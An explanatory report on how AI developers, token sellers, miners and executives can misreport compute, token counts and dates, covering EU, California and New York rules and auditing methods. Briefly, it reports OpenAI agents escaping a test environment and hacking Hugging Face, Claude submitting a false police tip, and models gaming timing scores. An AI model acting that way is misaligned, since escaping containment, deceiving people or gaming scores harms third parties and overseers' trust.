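Peak speed also depends on the number format, because most AI chips do more operations per second at lower precision. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so a company has to use the peak speed for the format it used. An outsider who guesses the wrong format can easily get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two.

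### What counts in the EU

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions for narrow models, such as one that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

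The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities comparable to those of the most advanced models and could therefore pose "systemic risk". The model's developer must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and cyberattack.

The Commission's general rule for this higher threshold is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what a company must include and what it may leave out.

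| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later training of the same model | Tests of the model's abilities and safety |
| Generating artificial training data that isn't public | Generating artificial data that is public |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the company reuses | Training a "parent" model used in distillation |
| Artificial data that the company generates but discards when selecting the best | Failed experiments whose results the company discards |

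If a company generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the staff learn only what to avoid, the company need not count the computation it used. In practice, it may not always be clear whether a company was selecting data or abandoning an experiment.

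The exclusion of distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, could matter more. Epoch AI lists distillation among the methods that existing rules often leave out. A small model distilled from a very large one can therefore have a low official compute total, even though its abilities depend on much more computation. Even if the developer reports that total accurately, readers could get a poor idea of how capable the model is.

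The definition also changes between the two thresholds. Under the guidelines, a company counts only computation that directly changes the parameters of a model without systemic risk. To check whether the model exceeds 10²⁵, the company must use the broader count. The same model can thus have two correct totals, so a published figure means little unless the company explains what it counted.

### A 30 per cent margin

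Companies may use any method to estimate their compute if, in their "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. Companies must document their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result.

A company that reports 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.26 × 10²⁵. The legal threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company would have more duties than the reported figure would imply. But the discrepancy alone wouldn't be evidence of dishonesty, because an honest estimate could be wrong by the same amount.

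This tolerance is much looser than the one in Bitcoin's BIP 54, which lets miners change the average time between blocks by less than 1 per cent. But the Commission, unlike Bitcoin's participants, can ask to see the calculation, and a company that chose every uncertain assumption to lower its total would have to explain each one.

A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the company arrived at it. The company in the worked example would report 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which doesn't show whether the model was exactly at the threshold or slightly above it.

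The Commission can also demand information, test models itself and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. The technical documentation that companies must provide on request covers computing resources and energy consumption, according to the Commission's published answers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

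The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Still, the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that counts compute differently takes a legal risk.

### When the two weeks begin

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission reasons that companies reserve chips well before training starts and can usually foresee how much compute they will use, so it expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring compute during training and for as long as the model is in use.

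In the 30-day example, the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP late on the 29th day, but the deadline for notifying the Commission depends on when the company knew it would. If the company planned a 30-day run from the start, it knew before training began, so it had to notify the Commission by day 14 at the latest. If it planned a 28-day run and decided on day 20 to add two days, it had until day 34.

The chips do the same work in both cases, so even a perfect record of their activity would show when the model crossed the threshold but not when the company knew it would. The Commission would need planning documents, chip reservations or messages between staff to establish that.

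The other duties apply from the moment a model meets the threshold, even if the company notifies the Commission late or not at all. If the company fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as one with systemic risk and fine the company. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but it must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, it can reverse that decision if it later finds that the argument relied on incorrect or misleading information.

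### California's rules

California's law on advanced AI, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model and intends to use that much compute, so its legal status can depend on its plans, as in the EU. But SB 53 doesn't require a compute notification like the EU's. The developer must publish a report by the time it releases a frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include training compute.

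A model's release date is easy to check, since customers can see when it becomes available, but outsiders can't easily check when a company starts using it internally. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses a new model only for its own work hasn't deployed it and has no release to report.

Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office keeps these summaries confidential. The law doesn't require a summary to include the date internal use began, so even the office may not learn it.

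The EU's rules also cover some internal use, because the European Commission treats a model as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The company is likely to know before anyone else whether a particular internal use is essential.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about a frontier model's catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban doesn't mention training compute, so a false compute figure would probably violate it only if the figure misled people about one of those subjects.

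The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they report. Without the capacity to evaluate AI systems, which the paper says California needs to strengthen, the state would mostly have to trust the companies.

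### New York's rules

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final version is close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that both require the same safety frameworks and public reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that they cover similar models and companies, although New York's law exempts universities and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. New York also requires developers to register and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce the law.

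According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the Act barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required. The word "knowingly" would make enforcement harder, because the state would need evidence of what the company knew as well as evidence that the document was wrong. California's good-faith exemption could make enforcement harder for a similar reason.

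| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | Similar scope to California |
| Deadline for serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline in the guidelines | 24 hours | 24 hours |
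| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, rising to $3 million |

The figures for New York's penalties come from a secondary source, AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The higher penalty is for repeated violations. Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

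### Deadlines that begin with a discovery

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours. New York's 24-hour deadline also applies to a developer that discovers such a risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

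Suppose an incident happens on 1 March and the company reports it on 5 May. The report is on time if the company's staff discovered the incident on 20 April, but 49 days late if they discovered it on 2 March. The report could be identical in both cases, because SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident but not the date of its discovery. The Office of Emergency Services could add the discovery date to the form, but it would still be relying on the company's own account.

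Honest companies may also find it hard to date a discovery. An automated monitor might flag an odd action on Monday, an engineer might look at it on Thursday, and a lawyer might conclude two weeks later that it meets the legal definition. Any of those dates could arguably count as the date of discovery under the law as quoted in the bill.

There are still good reasons to count the deadline from discovery. A company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and a deadline counted from the incident itself would penalise companies for finding old problems and might discourage them from looking.

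In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident, and there is no sign that it gave a false date. The tip injured nobody, so it was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53. But a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident, even if that is most of two months.

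Records and witnesses can help establish when a company discovered something. A monitor's alerts normally have timestamps, although the company keeps those records. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. An employee who remembers a meeting on 2 March can provide evidence from outside the company's official report.

Companies also have to decide whether an incident meets the definition. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that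 California said this didn't meet the reporting threshold. Even a serious incident may therefore have no reporting deadline.

### What companies publish voluntarily

Some developers publish part of the calculation in a model card, a document that describes a model. In one of the Commission's examples, the model card for an image generator reports 200,000 chip-hours on a named type of chip. This gives the number of chips multiplied by the time, and the chip's peak speed is roughly known, but the Commission still had to assume the utilisation. At 50 per cent, the total is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold for general-purpose models, while at 40 per cent it would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, just below it.

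The card is more useful than a total alone because readers can see which number is missing and try different values for it. But even if the reported chip-hours are exactly right, readers can't tell from the card whether the model is above or below the threshold.

The largest companies have recently begun to publish a different measure, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a record of the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

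Loss can't be converted into training compute, because a company with better methods or data reaches the same loss with fewer operations. Kaplan also points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Readers can therefore use two companies' loss curves to compare one part of their results, but not how much computation they used or how long training took.

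Anthropic has also published measurements of the share of its AI research that AI systems perform, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute between activities. The compute measurement is the closest of the three to a compute report, but it covers the company's overall chip use, while the legal thresholds depend on how many operations went into a single model.

### How far outside estimates miss

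Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. He puts most of the 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable available. backslashN also quotes the statement that many "used considerably less" and notes a clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining.

Vladimir Nesov estimated that one family of Claude models was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If those models are below Anthropic's upper limit, his estimate was at least three times too high. Nobody outside the company can say exactly how far off it was, because Anthropic didn't give a figure for each model. The estimate would be 3.3 times too high if the true figure was 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 15 times too high if it was 2 × 10²⁵.

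Modest errors in the inputs can produce errors of this size. The hardware method multiplies four numbers, so an outsider who overestimates each by 20 per cent gets about twice the true total, and one who underestimates each by 20 per cent gets about 41 per cent of it. Independent mistakes would often partly cancel out, so estimates that are usually too high suggest that the estimators shared a mistaken assumption.

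Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. If so, someone who assumes that a much better model needed much more compute will overestimate the compute used to train it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the company whose figures are in question.

Outside estimates are still good enough to expose a report that is wrong by a factor of 100, such as one that gives 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁶. They are too imprecise to show whether a company that reports 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP should have reported 1.04 × 10²⁵, which regulators need to know when a model is close to a threshold.

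If Anthropic counts operations as California's SB 53 does, its statement implies that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not frontier models under that law. It would not have to publish the required report when it releases one of them, or tell the state about a critical safety incident involving one, although the law encourages companies to report such incidents anyway. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Nesov thinks its largest models probably exceed that. The models below 10²⁶ could still be well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

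Efficient training also creates a problem for proposals to control AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN worries that groups of chips too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, or may already be able to. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the worked example would take about 289 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Singer and colleagues say the decisions California still has to make in applying SB 53 include which companies a law should cover.

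## Do AI companies gain from misreporting as miners do?

AI companies can gain from misreporting, as miners can, but they usually have more to lose if someone finds out. F2Pool risked almost nothing by misdating its blocks. An AI company risks a fine if it gives a regulator a false compute figure, and it may lose customers if it overcharges them.

### Gain, detection and penalty

For a party that cares only about money, a false report pays when

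G > p × L,

where G is the gain from the false report, p is the probability that someone detects it, and L is everything the party would then lose. If it costs money to make the report convincing, that cost reduces G.

Suppose a company could save €10 million in testing and paperwork by reporting a compute figure just below the EU's threshold. If its turnover is €20 billion, the EU can fine it up to €600 million. At that maximum, the false report pays on average only if the probability of detection is below about 1.7 per cent. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, so a false report that saves it the same amount pays if the probability of detection is below about 67 per cent.

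The €10 million is an invented figure. Deterrence would be weaker in practice because regulators rarely have to impose the maximum fine. With a maximum of $1 million, as in California, a fine alone wouldn't deter either company even if detection were certain. To deter them, L would have to include other losses, such as the loss of customers or investors.

### Statements nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that people can make freely and nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, after which the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The sender can lie, but the message can still be informative if their interests are close enough. In effect, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's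 *Cheap Talk*, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can't say anything useful.

For example, suppose a regulator wants to match its scrutiny of a company to the compute the company used, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 where every value is equally likely. The company always wants scrutiny 0.1 lower than the regulator does. If the regulator believed exact figures, a company that used 0.5 would report 0.4. Once the regulator learned to add 0.1, the company would report 0.3, and exact figures would soon be useless to the regulator.

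But the company could credibly say whether it is below or above 0.7. The regulator would respond with the average of the range, 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A company at 0.5 wants scrutiny of 0.4, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully says "below". A company at 0.8 wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "above". The boundary is 0.7 because a company exactly there wants 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. If companies wanted scrutiny lower by 0.25 or more, no boundary would work and the regulator would learn nothing.

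Companies have less reason to report honestly under a legal threshold, because the regulator can't adjust their duties in response to what they report. A company that only wants to avoid the duties will say it is below the threshold, whatever its true figure is. The regulator therefore learns something from the report only if the company would lose something by lying.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a party can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. A proof of work is close to verifiable disclosure, and a miner's timestamp within the permitted limits is close to cheap talk. A report from a company that could face a fine is somewhere in between.

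### When checking costs money

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements in which only one party knows a fact, such as its own income, unless someone pays to verify it. This helps explain why ordinary debt is so simple. The lender pays to inspect the borrower's accounts only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, because a dishonest borrower would make that claim.

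A regulator could choose which AI companies to audit in the same way. If a high compute figure brings costly duties, companies have little reason to overstate their compute to the regulator, so it makes sense to concentrate on figures slightly below the threshold.

The regulator needn't audit all of those. If an audit always finds the truth, auditing one report in 50 at random gives a 2 per cent chance of detecting a false report, which is enough to deter the company with the €20 billion turnover in the earlier example. To deter the start-up, the regulator would have to audit more than two reports in three, which may cost more than the duties are worth. Raising the minimum fine would be cheaper.

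### Charging by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token and count the tokens themselves. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show that this gives sellers a financial reason to overstate the count.

A seller can report more tokens than the model generated without changing the text, because the same word can be divided into tokens in several ways. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the seller claims it wrote four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The seller's revenue depends on the tokens it reports, but its costs depend on the tokens the model generated, so almost all the revenue from an invented token is profit.

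Competition can strengthen the incentive to misreport. A dishonest seller could charge half an honest rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. It would earn the same revenue per answer while appearing to be half the price.

A law could require sellers to disclose how probable each token was, so that customers would notice an unnatural division of the text. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the plausible-looking division with the most tokens is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a dishonest seller can overcharge without finding that division. In tests with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a simple method overcharged customers by up to 11.2, 1.8 or 0.28 per cent, depending on how many unlikely tokens the model's settings allowed. All three tests used a setting that makes text more varied, which people often want for creative writing, so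 a seller might gain less on ordinary work.

The seller also needs some computing power to check that each false count looks plausible. Overcharging is profitable if the probability that the count looks plausible, multiplied by the extra revenue, exceeds the cost of checking. This is the condition from the start of the section, with the cost of concealment in place of the penalty. In the most favourable test, the seller gained more than 10.5 per cent after paying for the checks.

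### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging for characters instead of tokens, since customers can count characters themselves. "Damascus" has eight characters however the seller divides it into tokens. They also prove that a method that prices each part of a text separately and adds up the prices can remove the incentive to misreport tokens only if it charges for each character.

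Sellers can keep their average profit by multiplying the old price per token by the average number of tokens per character. If a seller charges $10 per million tokens and a token has four characters on average, the new price is $2.50 per million characters.

The disadvantage is that profits then vary from text to text, because the seller's costs still depend on tokens. Suppose a million tokens cost $6 to generate. If they average four characters each, they bring in $10, a profit of $4. If they average two, as might happen with some languages, they bring in only $5, a loss of $1. Sellers might respond by avoiding unprofitable languages or charging more for them.

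Charging by the character works only for text that the customer can see. Several large providers charge for all of a reasoning model's intermediate steps but show customers only a summary, so customers cannot count the tokens or characters themselves. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a single request with 2,624 reasoning tokens.

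### Auditing the token count

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that a seller who inflates the token count, unlike one who substitutes a cheaper model, doesn't change the answers. Customers therefore can't detect a false count on their own, and an auditor needs some access to the model.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit for text that the customer can see. The auditor knows how probable the model finds each token and can use this to estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for a given text. The estimate is subtracted from the seller's count to give the excess, E. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

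new score = old score × (1 + λ × E),

where λ is the weight that the auditor gives to each extra token. If the score exceeds 20, the auditor concludes that the seller is misreporting.

If the seller is honest, E averages zero, so the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever exceeding 20. If λ is 0.1 and a dishonest seller adds two tokens to every answer, the score grows by about 20 per cent with each answer and exceeds 20 after 17 answers. In experiments with several kinds of misreporting, the audit detected dishonest sellers within about 70 answers.

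Auditors can do this for models that anyone can download, or for private ones if the law gives them access. The audit combines many of a seller's answers, so, like the analysis of F2Pool's timestamps, it is better for detecting repeated misreporting than for correcting a particular bill.

Guo and colleagues show that random checks can work even if each check is weak. Suppose a seller cheats on 10 per cent of requests and a check detects only 1 per cent of the dishonest answers. Each audited request then has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the seller. About 3,000 audited requests give a 95 per cent chance of exposing it at least once, which is very few requests for a service that handles billions a day. This assumes that the seller can't tell the auditor's requests from ordinary ones and has to prove afterwards how it produced the answers.

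Evidence independent of the seller matters more than a clever test. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines three audits and concludes that none can guarantee an honest count while the seller controls the evidence.

A bill can also be false when every receipt on it is authentic. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that passes a customer's requests to other companies and collects their receipts. The broker could count one receipt twice and leave out another, and an auditor who checked the receipts one at a time would find nothing wrong. Du and colleagues propose matching each receipt to exactly one request, but the companies involved would have to sign records of what they sent and received.

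### What resellers charged

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten resellers that offer several companies' models through one account. For GPT-4o, eight charged exactly what their published prices and reported usage implied, and the other two charged 7.6 and 62.8 per cent more.

These overcharges didn't depend on a false token count. Customers could have found them by multiplying the reported tokens by the published price, which suggests that few customers check their bills. The study doesn't show whether the resellers overcharged on purpose or whether there was another cause, such as an undisclosed fee or an outdated price list.

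A bill can also match the reported usage even when that usage looks odd. One of the eight resellers reported about 365,000 output tokens for the test, compared with about 201,000 from OpenAI's own service. The reseller may have counted too many tokens, used a different model, or produced longer answers.

A seller can overcharge even with an accurate count, by secretly making the model write longer answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for signs of this by adding an instruction that normally lengthens answers. The instruction has less effect if the seller has already lengthened them. Chen and colleagues found this weaker effect in 7 of 15 services, but they warn that it doesn't prove deliberate padding, because they couldn't see how the services worked.

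Another reason for caution is that Chen and colleagues developed the audit on four open models, where its false alarm rate averaged less than 2 per cent. None of the four services that offered GPT-4o mini showed the pattern, while seven of the other 11 did. Padding might be more common at the other 11, or their models might respond differently to the added instruction. Testing the same models through OpenAI's own service would help settle this.

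Charging by the character wouldn't discourage padding, because a longer answer has more characters. A fixed price per answer would discourage it, but would also give sellers a reason to make answers too short.

### One figure, several audiences

A seller of tokens always gains from a higher count, but the figure that benefits an AI developer depends on who receives it. A regulator may impose fewer duties if training compute is low. A high figure may impress investors because it suggests that the company can afford large projects, but so may a low one, because it suggests that the company is efficient.

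A company could also gain from reporting a date as earlier or later than it was. It might want to announce a model early to appear ahead of its competitors, but claim that it discovered an incident later than it really did, so that its report meets the deadline.

These mixed incentives offer some protection against misreporting. If a company gives regulators a low figure and investors a high one, anyone who sees both can ask for an explanation. Blockchains lack this check because a miner writes only one timestamp on each block. But companies can often avoid contradicting themselves by giving each audience a different figure that is true.

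### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A well-known cost figure from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how a true number can mislead. According to Heise's *DeepSeek*, the company's paper on its V3 model described training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, totaling just under 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.6 million. If all the chips ran continuously, the training took about 57 days.

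The paper said that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, but many people took it to be the cost of developing the model. The figure left out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which developers remove or change part of a design to see what difference it makes. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* originally called the cited numbers "not yet true". Its author later added a note explaining that the phrase referred mainly to the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had explicitly said that its figure wasn't the full cost.

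*DeepSeek Debates*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. The $1.6 billion is about 285 times DeepSeek's figure, but the two don't conflict, because DeepSeek shared those servers with the investment fund High-Flyer and they were also used for research, answering users' requests and trading. The cost of V3 alone, including the research behind it, is presumably between the two figures.

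People were still arguing about this nearly two years after the model's release. Huxiu's November article *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) mentions American podcasts whose speakers called the $6 million figure a misreading and suggested that the real cost might be hundreds of millions. These remarks are only commentary and don't narrow the range much.

None of this shows that DeepSeek gave a false figure. It disclosed the chip-hours, the assumed rent and what the total left out, so readers could recalculate the total with a different rent. The misunderstanding arose when people repeated the total without the caveat. A company could predict this whether it wanted to impress investors or was only reporting what it had measured. An overseer who wants the full cost therefore has to ask for it and define what it includes.

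### How far the comparison with miners goes

The analogy between AI companies and miners holds for the basic incentive, because in both cases someone else acts on a number that the reporter supplies. The table also includes language models that are scored on the programs they write, and companies that charge by the token.

| Reporter | What a false report can bring | Direction that pays | Main constraints |
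|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | More blocks, or blocks that win ties | Earlier or later, depending on the difficulty rule | Limits on dates, need for mining power, public record of all dates |
| Language model | A higher score, which can reinforce the behaviour in training | Shorter times | Timers that the program can't reach, review of its code |
| Token seller | More revenue per answer | More tokens | Audits, competitors, customers who leave |
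| AI developer | Fewer duties, or more investment | Lower or higher, depending on the audience | Fines, employees, business records, reputation |

AI companies and miners face very different constraints on misreporting. A miner can write a false date without anyone's help, and the network can only accept or reject the block. At an AI company, several people would probably have to agree on a false compute figure or keep quiet about it, and some laws protect employees who report such conduct. Companies that rent chips also leave usage records and invoices with the cloud provider, which may not want to help them deceive a regulator.

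Companies also deal with the same customers and regulators repeatedly. Suppose a token seller makes $200 a month from a customer and could make another $50 by overcharging. If the customer would otherwise stay for 20 more months, the seller risks $4,000 of future profit. Overcharging then pays only if the chance of detection is below 1.25 per cent a month. F2Pool's miners, by contrast, shared in the pool's gains and had no reason to leave.

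These are good reasons to expect fewer outright lies from AI developers than from miners, but they are weaker reasons to expect fewer favourable estimates and narrow definitions. An employee can report a forged record, but may see nothing wrong with a cautious assumption about utilisation that keeps the total below a threshold. A cloud provider's invoices show how many chip-hours a company paid for, but not how many went into a particular model. The constraints also work only if someone eventually checks. American companies that dated their own stock options faced most of the same constraints, and many falsified the dates anyway.

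### Companies that dated their own stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. If the shares cost $25 today but cost $20 three weeks ago, the company can backdate the option, which means recording the grant as if it had happened three weeks ago. The executive can then buy shares for $5 less than they are worth. On 100,000 options that is an immediate gain of $500,000, and the company's records show an ordinary grant at the market price.

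Like a miner, the company wrote the date itself, and the date determined the reward. Before August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the company's financial year ended to report a stock option grant to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The company therefore had months to look back and pick a grant date when the share price had been low. From 29 August 2002, the SEC required executives to report grants within two business days.

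In *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, Heron and Lie (2006) used this change to test for backdating. Researchers already knew that share prices tended to fall just before the reported grant dates and rise just after. Backdating could explain this pattern, but the rise could also have occurred because executives timed real grants to come before good news. If backdating was the main cause, the pattern should have weakened once companies had less time to choose a date.

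The pattern weakened under the new rule, which set a two-day deadline for reporting grants. Heron and Lie measured how much share prices moved beyond what the wider market would explain. The average movement was about six times as large under the old rule as under the new one in the week before a grant, and about five times as large in the week after. The pattern disappeared for grants that executives reported within one day and was strongest for those that missed the deadline.

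Heron and Lie considered whether companies had become more careful after the collapse of Enron and other scandals. That might explain part of the decline, but not why the pattern depended on how quickly executives filed their reports. Honest companies may also have filed sooner, so the difference between prompt and late reports may reflect the companies' honesty as well as the effect of the deadline.

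In a later study, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was. For each grant, they compared the return on the shares in the 20 trading days after the reported date with the return in the 20 days before. If the date is honest, the later return should be the lower one about half the time. They assumed that with a manipulated date it never is. If q is the share of all grants in which the later return was lower, then

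share manipulated = 1 − 2q.

For instance, if the later return was lower for 38.5 per cent of grants, then 77 per cent of grants (twice 38.5) were honest and the other 23 per cent were manipulated.

| Unscheduled grants at the market price | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all grants | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
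| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

The estimates include some other practices, such as granting options just before good news. These seem to have been rare, since the estimate for all grants reported within one day was only 0.3 per cent. Heron and Lie concluded that 29.2 per cent of the 7,774 companies in their sample had manipulated at least one grant between 1996 and 2005.

Those companies had auditors, employees, shareholders and a regulator that could punish them. The SEC treated backdating as fraud if a company failed to record the hidden discount as an expense, and in 2003 it accused Peregrine Systems of understating its expenses by about $90 million in this way. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or were under government investigation. For years before that, detection was so unlikely that these constraints failed to deter nearly a third of companies.

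The two-day rule made backdating easier to detect because the SEC recorded when each report arrived. An executive who pretended that a grant was three weeks old now had to file a visibly late report. Backdating continued, partly because late reports were too common to be very suspicious. In the last four months of 2002, only 66 per cent of grants were reported on time. Stricter enforcement of the deadline would probably have made the rule more effective.

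The same approach would help with only some reports by AI companies. Heron and Lie could compare the grant dates with public share prices to see which dates would have paid. Training compute has no comparable public record. A short deadline also prevents only backdating, so a company could still claim to have discovered an incident later than it did.

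## What can cryptography and hardware prove about time and computation?

The two-day rule for stock options exposed late reports because the SEC itself recorded when each one arrived. Cryptography can show that a digital record was made between two dates without an official to receive it, and that a certain amount of computation went into a result. But it can't show that a company did no other computation, which the company would have to prove if it says it stayed below a legal threshold. To check that, an overseer has to account for the company's chips, and most of the technology for doing so was unfinished when researchers surveyed it in 2024 and 2025.

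### Showing that a record existed by a certain date

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to date a file even when its author can change both the file and the computer's clock. The file's author sends only its hash to a timestamping service, so the file stays secret. The service issues a certificate that contains the hash and part of the previous certificate. To insert a backdated certificate, the service would have to change every later one, and other customers already hold those.

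In 1995 Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing a hash in the New York Times every week, calculated from all the hashes its customers had sent in. To check a file, a reader hashes it, combines the result with a few other hashes that the customer has kept, and compares the final hash with the printed one. Someone who wanted to backdate a file into that week would have to change every copy of the newspaper. Nakamoto later started from the same technique.

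An AI company could publish hashes of its training logs in the same way. It could then keep the logs secret, but if it shortened one before handing it over, the overseer would notice. The hash wouldn't show when staff wrote the log, whether it was accurate or whether there was another log.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related method for governments that don't trust each other. A government hands over a complete, encrypted declaration at the start of negotiations and reveals parts of it as talks progress. It therefore has to commit to the whole declaration before it knows which parts the other side will ask to see.

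### Showing that a record was made after a certain date

To show that a record is no older than a certain date, its author can include something that nobody could have known earlier. Bitcoin's first block contains a headline from The Times of 3 January 2009 about a "second bailout for banks", so Nakamoto can't have finished the block before that headline existed. On 8 January, Nakamoto released the Bitcoin software, which contained the block's hash, so the block must date from the few days in between. Its timestamp is 3 January, which is consistent with this evidence but not proven by it.

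A headline isn't ideal, because people at the newspaper know it before readers do. The hash of a recent Bitcoin block is better, since nobody can predict it before a miner finds the block.

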